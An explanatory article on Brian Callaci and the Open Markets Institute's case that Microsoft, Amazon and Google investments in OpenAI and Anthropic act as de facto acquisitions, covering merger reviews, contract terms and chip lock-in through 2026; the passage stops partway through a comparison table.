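# Brian Callaci, the Open Markets Institute and Big Tech's stakes in AI startups

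## Who Brian Callaci is and what the argument claims

Brian Callaci is the chief economist of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research and advocacy group based in Washington, D.C. and Brussels. Since 2023 the institute has argued that the largest technology companies are using investments to gain power over the young AI companies most likely to challenge them. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three investors are also cloud providers that sell the startups compute, the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run AI models.

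None of the three bought its startup outright. The institute thinks this matters little, because money, a supply contract and early access to technology can together give an investor the same control as a purchase, making the deal a de facto acquisition.

Before joining the Open Markets Institute, Callaci earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and worked for two labor organizations, the Strategic Organizing Center and Workers United/SEIU, according to his staff profile, *Brian Callaci*. He studies how market structure and antitrust law affect employers' power over workers. In *How Antitrust Can Help Tame Capital and Empower Labor*, he and Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, wrote about how the antitrust and labor movements have recently come together. The institute says he recently testified in Minnesota for a ban on non-compete clauses, which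 stop workers from joining a rival firm, and in Portland, Oregon, for a ban on algorithmic price-fixing in housing.

Callaci has made no known public statement on the Microsoft, Amazon or Google deals, or on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into them. His colleagues wrote the institute's papers on AI, so the claims in those papers are theirs.

### Franchising as control by contract

Callaci's main example is the franchise. A franchisee owns a restaurant or a repair shop, hires its staff and bears its losses, but operates under the brand of another company, the franchisor. In *Control Without Responsibility* (2020), Callaci contrasts franchising with the vertical integration of the big companies of the late nineteenth century, which owned the assets at each stage of the business and employed the workers. Franchise chains of the mid-twentieth century became just as uniform without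 owning their outlets. They relied on vertical restraints, which are contract terms that limit, for example, the prices a separate firm may charge or the suppliers it may use.

The franchisor thus directs the business, while the franchisee legally owns it and employs its staff. In *What Do Franchisees Do?*, Callaci argues that brands such as McDonald's and Dunkin' Donuts can shape working conditions for people they do not employ, and that the contracts send as much income as possible to headquarters. His 2026 book *Chains of Command* follows the decades of lobbying and litigation by which, according to the New Books Network, franchisors overcame the courts' initial resistance. The American Prospect's 2026 review of the book described a man with two Quiznos sandwich shops who had spent $100,000 and 18 months fighting the chain over a clause on venue and arbitration, without any court yet hearing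 the merits of his case.

Callaci and Vaheesan turned this history into a legal argument in the Open Markets Institute's *Antitrust Remedies for Fissured Work*. "Fissured work" is the economist David Weil's term for arrangements such as franchising and gig work, in which a lead company keeps control but does not employ the workers itself. From the 1940s through the 1970s, they write, the US Supreme Court generally did not let corporations use contracts to control the business decisions of their distributors and suppliers. Then the Chicago School, a group of scholars who saw most such contracts as efficient, persuaded the courts. Callaci and Vaheesan think the Chicago School relied on doubtful assumptions and overlooked less restrictive ways to achieve the same ends. They want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prohibit or limit a range of vertical restraints.

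The franchise industry rejects this account. MSA Worldwide's *Chains of Command*, a response to the book from a consultancy that advises franchisors, calls it "advocacy with footnotes" and says that brand standards come from federal law and do not amount to control over employment. This objection has some merit. Under US trademark law, a company that licenses its name is expected to police what others sell under it, so some restrictions would appear in a franchise contract even if the franchisor did not want to dominate anyone. Similarly, some protective terms are ordinary when an investor puts billions of dollars into a startup, and their presence in a contract proves little until one knows what they allow the investor to do.

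Callaci is not known to have compared franchises with AI deals, so the comparison should not be credited to him. The two are similar in legal form because OpenAI and Anthropic, like franchisees, are separate companies with their own managers and staff, and much of what their investors can require of them depends on contracts. But a franchisee usually signs the franchisor's standard contract and sells the franchisor's product under the franchisor's name, whereas an AI startup negotiates its terms, sells its own models under its own name and, where the contract allows, can make cloud providers compete for its business. Callaci's research is a reason to examine AI startups' contracts with investors as closely as their shareholdings, but it does not show what those contracts contain.

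### The institute's argument, step by step

Max von Thun, who directs the institute's European work, has contributed to nearly all of its main papers on these deals. He wrote the report behind the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), published that November, with Karina Montoya and Barry Lynn, the executive director. He had made a shorter version of the case alone a month earlier. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, makes the case most fully. The institute has continued to produce work on AI without Callaci's name on it, including a report by his colleague Matthew Scherer on the financial risks of an AI bubble, which is discussed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026).

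The argument begins with the cost of training and hosting a large model, which von Thun and Hanley write is so high that an independent startup can hardly survive without an outside sponsor. The startup needs a lot of capital or a special deal with a large cloud provider, and often the same company offers both.

Few companies can play that part. Lynn, von Thun and Montoya put the combined share of Google, Amazon and Microsoft at over two-thirds of a global cloud market with $600 billion in annual revenue, a figure that Iyer (2023) cites from their report in *The AI Supply Chain*. Von Thun and Hanley estimate that Nvidia, which designs the most advanced chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, each hold roughly 80 to 95 percent of their markets. When chips are scarce, the richest buyers can outbid everyone else, and in 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each had between $75 billion and $100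 billion in cash. The cloud figure covers all rented computing, including ordinary websites and payroll systems, so it gives only a rough idea of how many firms could supply the large clusters of AI chips that a leading developer needs.

The cloud providers then invest in the startups. By 2024 Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon together had put $6 billion into Anthropic. According to von Thun and Hanley, the startup usually receives compute, money and help selling its product. In return, the investor gets privileged or exclusive access to the startup's technology, a share in its future success and a large customer for its cloud business, so part of the investment can come back as revenue.

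After such a deal, the investor supplies the startup's compute and may also distribute its models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, a service that gives cloud customers access to models from several developers. The investor also competes with the startup, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI. Von Thun and Hanley see this as a conflict of interest. A cloud provider could promote its own or its partner's models above others, bundle them with cloud services, reserve the best computing resources for them, or degrade the service that a threatening rival receives. Degrading a rival's service would be foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by making either more expensive. Much of this part of the report concerns what the companies could do and have a motive to do. Its evidence of actual conduct comes largely from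 older disputes in other markets, such as the one over Google ranking its own shopping service above its rivals'.

Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, called Big Tech's stakes in AI startups "an insurance policy", because an investor whose in-house AI effort fails still has access to a model that works. He also compared the deals to "killer acquisitions", a term for takeovers that remove a future competitor, and gave Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and Google's of YouTube as examples. The term fits these examples only loosely, since economists coined it for buyers who shut down the target's product, and WhatsApp and YouTube both survived and grew. They did lose the chance to become independent rivals to their buyers, and von Thun fears the same for OpenAI and Anthropic.

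The last step of the argument concerns competition after the deal is signed. Von Thun and Hanley argue that OpenAI has little reason to compete hard with Microsoft if doing so would put its funding and compute at risk, and that Microsoft, with billions at stake in OpenAI, has little reason to build competing frontier models. Their one example is that Microsoft retired its Cortana voice assistant after launching Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. This is weak evidence, because Cortana was an older and much less capable product that Microsoft might well have replaced whoever had built the successor. The argument that the partnership reduces competition is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the investment is insurance against the failure of in-house work, since that assumes the in-house work continues.

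Readers don't have to take the institute's word for the mechanism. Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, told GZERO Media in *Governments sniff around Microsoft's OpenAI deal* that partial ownership could "soften" competition between Microsoft and OpenAI, either through board votes or because the two firms share sensitive information. Both routes can be checked against the facts of a particular deal.

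Customers are locked in when contracts, technology or fees make it very difficult or expensive to change supplier. Von Thun and Hanley cite studies of the cloud market by regulators in Britain, France and the Netherlands, which looked at the "egress fees" that providers charge customers for moving data out, at discounts and credits for favored customers, and at technical obstacles to switching. Those studies covered cloud customers in general. A startup that spends billions of dollars on compute may get better terms than an ordinary business, or it may be tied more tightly because its cloud provider is also its investor. Terms also change. In 2024 von Thun and Hanley described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but PYMNTS has reported a revised agreement that makes Microsoft the "primary" one.

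Outsiders can also lose. If a startup must buy all its compute from its investor, other cloud providers cannot bid for the business, and von Thun and Hanley expect this to raise prices. If the investor sees a new model before anyone else, its own products get a head start over those of companies that must wait.

The institute sees the stakes as political as much as economic. Its 2023 report asked regulators to put threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions first, and called for the reversal of investments and partnerships that give dominant platforms control over AI. Lynn made the same argument in January 2024, when the FTC opened a 6(b) inquiry, a study in which it compels companies to provide information without accusing them of breaking the law. In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech's Generative AI Partnerships*, he said that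 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were "already positioned to dominate AI" and urged the authorities to "strike at the root". The economic argument doesn't establish this political claim. An exclusive supply contract may raise prices for rival cloud providers' customers without affecting democracy, so a reader can accept the economic claim and still doubt the political one.

### Why a minority stake can escape merger review

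Merger review is a competition authority's power to examine a deal and block it or attach conditions. In many countries, the authority must show that a deal changes who controls a company before it can assess whether the deal would harm competition. A minority stake, meaning less than half of a company's shares, may fail that first test even if it cost billions.

British law sets that hurdle fairly low. The Competition and Markets Authority can act where an investor gains material influence, meaning it can affect a company's commercial policy but not dictate it. A holding above 25 percent is usually enough, and a smaller one may be if combined with board seats or other agreements. The deal must also meet a test of size or market share. In December 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed the institute's view, argued in its *Comments to the UK's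 Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI did not meet the legal criteria for a merger. The European Union sets a higher threshold than Britain, applying its merger rules when an investor acquires "decisive influence".

By contrast, Section 7 of the US Clayton Act can apply to a purchase of any amount of a competitor's capital if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, as a specialist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told GZERO Media. In practice, however, an investor can complete a very large deal before any official has looked at it, because companies must notify the authorities before completing large purchases of voting shares but not of non-voting shares.

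The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* presents a brief by Von Thun, Courtney Radsch and Michelle Nie, who believe that existing merger law in all three jurisdictions is enough to examine partnerships and, if necessary, block them. Their case is strongest in the United States, where the statute does not require control. In Britain and the European Union, an authority has to establish influence first, and economic dependence may not count as influence. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, from Common Wealth, a separate think tank, treats the cloud itself as a place where Amazon, Microsoft and Google exercise control without ownership. A competition lawyer would want more evidence of control, because a startup can rely on one supplier for nearly all its compute without that supplier having any say in what the startup builds, whom it hires or where it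 sells.

Three questions help to tell dependence from control in each of the deals:

1. Who holds votes and vetoes? The size of a stake matters less than the rights that come with it: voting shares, seats on the board, and the power to refuse consent to a sale or a new investor. Microsoft's position at OpenAI after the boardroom crisis of November 2023 shows how fine the distinctions can be. It obtained a non-voting observer seat, as Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) recounts, which let it follow the board's discussions without a vote on the outcome.

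2. What does the contract reserve to the investor? It may grant exclusive rights to supply compute, early access to new models, a license to the underlying technology or a share of revenue. Exclusive rights keep rivals out altogether, while privileged access leaves them in the market at a disadvantage.

3. What would leaving cost? The bill could include fees for moving data, payments still due under a long purchase commitment, and months of engineering to adapt models to another company's chips. A startup might also lose its next round of funding, or the sales channel through which many of its customers buy.

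## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have changed the terms of their deal at least five times since they signed it in 2019, so the answers to the three questions depend on the date. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the earlier contracts. In that decision, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) declined to investigate the partnership as a merger. The published version omits many passages the companies considered confidential, including some about how Microsoft used its rights.

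### The exclusive years, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercializing technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI described as a system with world-expert ability in more fields than any one person could master. Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and preferred licensing some of its technology to building a product. The Open Markets Institute would later cite the same need for capital as a reason to worry about the deal.

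The contract limited what Microsoft could earn. OpenAI's business was a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit parent, so investors could receive up to a set multiple of their money and the nonprofit would get the rest. Microsoft could appoint a director to the nonprofit's board but never did. It invested again in 2021. The CMA's published decision omits the amount, but it must have been about $2 billion, because the investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023 totalled $13 billion.

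The largest of these came in January 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion under an agreement due to last about eight years. OpenAI (2023) announced that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all of its work, including research, consumer products and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI also had to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft. Microsoft held an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, except that OpenAI kept the same rights for itself and sole rights to any AGI. Each company paid the other a share of the revenue it earned from the technology.

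Microsoft's formal say in how OpenAI was run shrank as its investment grew. Under the 2023 agreements, Microsoft could no longer appoint a director and could vote only on matters where investors usually have protection. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled strategy and daily management.

The $13 billion was also a commitment that Microsoft paid over several years. It had paid $11.6 billion by September 30, 2025, according to a company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. An investor can have more leverage before it has paid, though the public record does not show when Microsoft could have withheld the money.

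### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board did not consult Microsoft, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. The CMA later found that the board's reasons were unrelated to Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but lacked an owner's usual power to choose the chief executive or at least veto a dismissal.

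Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. On November 20 a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them. By that evening OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

Other rich companies could have offered the staff jobs, but Microsoft also owned the computers they worked on and had a license to much of what they had built. It could probably have carried on a good part of OpenAI's work without OpenAI, which made the staff's threat more credible. Microsoft's supply contract and license gave it influence that its votes as an investor did not.

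That influence depended on the staff, however, because Microsoft's offer would have achieved little if they had sided with the board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board, and its views on the new directors, which Altman passed on, were not decisive. The CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. Microsoft held the observer seat it obtained after the crisis only until July 2024.

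Microsoft and OpenAI's managers wanted the same thing during the November 2023 crisis, so it doesn't show what happens when they disagree. The CMA found better evidence of that in the companies' internal documents.

### Why the authorities did not review the deal

The CMA began looking at the partnership in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. British merger law recognizes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control (the ability to determine that policy), and legal control. Macfarlanes, a law firm, explains that an authority can review a deal only if it gives someone a level of control they did not have before. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. The CMA had not examined the investment then because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain, and it was now too late to do so. The CMA therefore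 had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA found that Microsoft's hold on compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision does not say why. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described several ways Microsoft could influence it and gave examples of Microsoft using them. By then OpenAI was planning a corporate restructuring and probably had an interest in portraying Microsoft as overbearing.

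Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI chose which models to build, made a deal with Apple, and in October 2024 raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity, except for the API, in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. It also let OpenAI build capacity with others. This allowed for Stargate, a data-center venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

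On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, so there was no merger to review. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry had opened only the day before, after 15 months of preliminary work.

The decision applied to the partnership "in its current form" and relied in particular on changes announced six weeks earlier. The CMA never ruled on whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI had to use Azure for everything. Companies under investigation can evidently avoid a review by loosening their contract. That isn't necessarily bad for competition, since OpenAI gained more freedom to buy elsewhere.

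Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had reached a similar result on different grounds. On November 15, 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, it announced that the partnership in its current form was not subject to German merger control. It thought Microsoft had probably gained a significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany then. It said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, said the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The Commission would still ask the companies more about their exclusivity clauses, which it can examine under antitrust rules without showing a change of control.

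All three authorities decided that they had no power to review the deal as a merger, and none decided whether it harmed competition. The CMA wrote that its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud providers' and office software makers' access to OpenAI's models (foreclosure), but it never had to test that concern against the facts. Microsoft therefore can't fairly cite these decisions as proof that the deal is harmless, nor can the institute cite the CMA's concerns as a finding of harm.

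The decisions are also evidence against the institute's view that existing merger law is enough. By the time OpenAI was important enough to worry the British and German authorities, Microsoft had already had influence over it for years. To use their merger powers, the authorities would have had to act in 2019, when OpenAI had hardly any commercial presence in either country.

### The 2025 restructuring and the 2026 amendment

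In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the change and now held a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on an earnings call that Microsoft had made about ten times its investment.

Microsoft seems to have had a strong bargaining position in these negotiations. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over the restructuring. The CMA classed this right as an ordinary investor protection, but such a veto can be very valuable when the other side urgently needs consent. The CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

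In the new agreement, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, which the earlier license had excluded. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, because an independent panel would have to verify the claim. This mattered because Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI.

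In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on compute and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, and OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Six months later the companies dropped exclusivity altogether. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft does not support the capabilities they need. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap. It owes these payments regardless of how its technology progresses, so they no longer depend on AGI.

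In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft also no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). It kept its 27 percent stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Neither company's announcement gives the percentage that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts it at 20 percent of total revenue in *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*.

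These terms appear to still be in force in December 2026. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a further revision in July, but the change he describes, the loss of exclusivity, dates from April. OpenAI's April announcement did not mention the $250 billion Azure commitment, but at the end of October 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the purchases as planned.

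### Whether OpenAI is still locked in

| Question | After the January 2023 deal | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds votes and vetoes? | The nonprofit controls OpenAI. Microsoft has investor protections but no right to a board seat. | Microsoft owns about 27 percent. The companies have announced no board seat for it. |
| What does the contract reserve to Microsoft? | Supply of all OpenAI's compute, an exclusive license, and a revenue share that runs both ways. | First release of products on Azure, a non-exclusive license through 2032, and a capped revenue share through 2030 that only OpenAI pays. |
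| What would leaving cost? | OpenAI cannot use another cloud provider unless Microsoft agrees. | OpenAI can use any cloud provider, but it has contracted for an extra $250 billion of Azure services. |

The contract has changed most. Microsoft's position as an owner has, if anything, become stronger, because a conventional stake has replaced its capped claim on profits. The stake alone would probably not give the CMA a new reason to review the deal, since Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI.

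The strongest evidence against lock-in is OpenAI's business with Amazon. Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion in February 2026, index.vn reported, and OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. A customer that could not change supplier could not have signed such a contract. The deal is weaker evidence about earlier years. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach", so OpenAI's management still regarded it as a constraint shortly before exclusivity ended.

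One argument that OpenAI is still tied to Microsoft is the revenue Microsoft earns from it. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), about 7 percent of the $331.8 billion total in its annual filing. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that the figure for the following quarter alone was $10 billion, or about 11 percent of revenue. The annual figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments as well as its cloud bills, so it overstates how much compute OpenAI buys from Microsoft.

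Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's contracted future revenue, according to the earnings call summarized in StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by degrading OpenAI's service. Microsoft has begun to spread its risk, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on a stake in Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

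Microsoft's license lets it use OpenAI's models in its own competing products through 2032, even if OpenAI moves all its new work to another cloud provider. This gives Microsoft a hold on OpenAI, but it isn't lock-in, because the license doesn't stop OpenAI from changing providers. If Sacra is right that the revenue share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft will also receive a share of what OpenAI sells through Amazon until the payments reach the cap.

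On balance, the contract locked OpenAI in until January 2025, and the companies have since removed most of its restrictions. The $250 billion commitment is a heavy obligation, but OpenAI can add other suppliers while meeting it. How far it limits OpenAI's choices depends on the payment schedule and the penalties for buying less, which neither company has published.

Other cloud providers have gained less than OpenAI has. According to index.vn, Amazon's cloud became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for businesses. Google and smaller cloud providers still cannot distribute it, now because of a contract with Amazon.

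## Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By the end of 2023 it had taken money from both Amazon and Google, which compete with each other in cloud computing and with Anthropic in AI. Neither got an exclusive right to supply Anthropic's compute. Anthropic has never depended on one investor the way OpenAI once depended on Microsoft, which makes it a harder case for the institute's claim that such deals amount to control.

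### The investments and the votes

Google bought about a tenth of Anthropic for roughly $300 million in early 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023, $2.75 billion in March 2024 and $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services its primary cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

The investments grew much larger in 2026. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) drew on Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. When Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in total. Google had invested about $23 billion and bought roughly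 another $10 billion of shares alongside the offering, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

Other suppliers also hold shares in Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Both bought more stock at the offering, where seven chip and cloud companies bought a total of $26 billion.

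After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg valued the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon made much of its early investment through loans that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, and it has converted only some of them. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent, probably of a larger total that includes shares not yet issued, and Google's at 14.99 percent. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do not prevent either from owning more.

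None of these shares carries a vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally turns into ordinary voting stock when the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. The seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so Amazon and Google together could not outvote them on those matters even if they held ordinary shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors.

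Microsoft also had few votes at OpenAI. Its influence came from its license to OpenAI's technology and the compute it supplied. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google therefore matter more than the class of shares the two companies hold.

### The investment and the cloud bill

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It owes these amounts even if it uses less capacity than it expected.

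For Amazon the comparison is:

- Cash invested since 2023: about $18 billion
- Minimum cloud spending over ten years: $110 billion
- Ratio: 110 ÷ 18, or about 6.1

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $6.10 at AWS by April 2036 for every dollar Amazon has invested in it. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover about 20 months of spending. Most of the money would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, although critics often describe such deals as circular because the investor's money returns to it as revenue.

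The same calculation for Google gives a ratio of about 3.7, including the shares it bought at the offering. Yet Google's contract is worth more per year, about $16.5 billion, because it is shorter. The ratio depends heavily on the contract's length, and it compares money already paid with money due over many years.

The ratio is an even poorer measure of control. If Amazon had signed the same cloud contract without investing anything, the ratio would be infinite, even though Amazon would have less power over Anthropic. The $110 billion isn't profit, since Amazon has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity.

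The burden also depends on how much Anthropic earns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the average annual minimum owed to Amazon is about a sixth of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than the entire Amazon minimum. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion, about six times that amount.

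The terms of the financing are better evidence of influence than the ratio. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion through 2030, with a reduction of up to $10 billion if it bought shares at the offering, which it did. Google's funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses the targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

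Von Thun and Hanley warned about this combination, in which one company supplies both the money and the compute and can make the money depend on the compute. Anthropic has $131.7 billion in hand and can do without either facility for now. Google's right to defer would matter most if sales fell, because Anthropic would then need the cash and still owe its cloud minimums. Outsiders can't say how likely that is because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets and capacity figures in the agreements it made public, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

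### Lock-in through chips

Customers can rent Nvidia's chips from almost any large cloud provider, but they rent Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips mainly from Google and Amazon themselves. A developer that builds its systems around one of these chips may therefore find it hard to switch cloud providers.

In principle a trained model can run on any of these chips, since it consists of numbers and instructions for combining them. Running it cheaply is harder, because engineers have to write fast versions of the basic operations for each type of chip, divide the model among thousands of chips, and translate the code with the chip maker's software. Then they must check that the model's answers are still as good. In the summer of 2025, faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and one of them was in software that prepares code for TPUs. Anthropic explained that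 September that each of its hardware platforms needs its own optimizations.

In a February 2026 article for the Open Markets Institute in *The Corner Newsletter*, Jack FitzGerald (2026) wrote that AI companies must either pay Nvidia's monopoly prices or commit to a cloud provider's chip and "remain beholden to a single supplier". He thought the cloud providers could make the chip market more competitive but had a reason not to, because competition would threaten the AI companies in which they had invested billions.

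Callaci's ownership figures were sound when he wrote. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then, and his figure of 14 percent for Google's stake is close to the one in the later prospectus. He put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 85 percent, within the range von Thun and Hanley gave. He also compared the $6,400 it costs to make a Blackwell chip with a price of up to $40,000, but this comparison is less useful because production cost leaves out the billions Nvidia spends on design and software.

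He also wrote that all three cloud providers charge excessive fees to customers who want to move their data to a competitor. In early 2024, however, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each said that customers leaving their clouds entirely could take their data out for free. A company that uses several clouds at once, as Anthropic does, can still face charges for moving data between them.

FitzGerald cites the CMA's finding that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year. This could be because they are locked in, but many may be content. Like the studies that von Thun and Hanley cited, the figure covers cloud customers in general. A company that adds a provider while keeping its existing ones, as Anthropic has repeatedly done, does not count as having switched, so the figure gives little idea of how locked in Anthropic is.

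The argument's weakest claim is that a company relying on TPUs can get them only from Google. Anthropic plans to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and Google is only one of the suppliers. Anthropic also leases chips directly from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. FitzGerald had seen little reason to expect such a move. Even with more sellers, Google would still control the TPU's design, and software written for TPUs would still need more work to run on Trainium.

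Anthropic has already done most of the work of adapting its software to different chips. It uses Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Rijo quotes its description of them as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic wrote that description for investors, and probably not every task moves between chips as easily as it suggests. But few companies can afford to support four kinds of chip, so FitzGerald's argument applies better to smaller startups than to Anthropic, the startup his institute's papers discuss most.

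### Whether several investors prevent control

| Question | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds votes and vetoes? | Amazon has no votes with its 14.6 percent. | Google has no votes with its 13.4 percent. |
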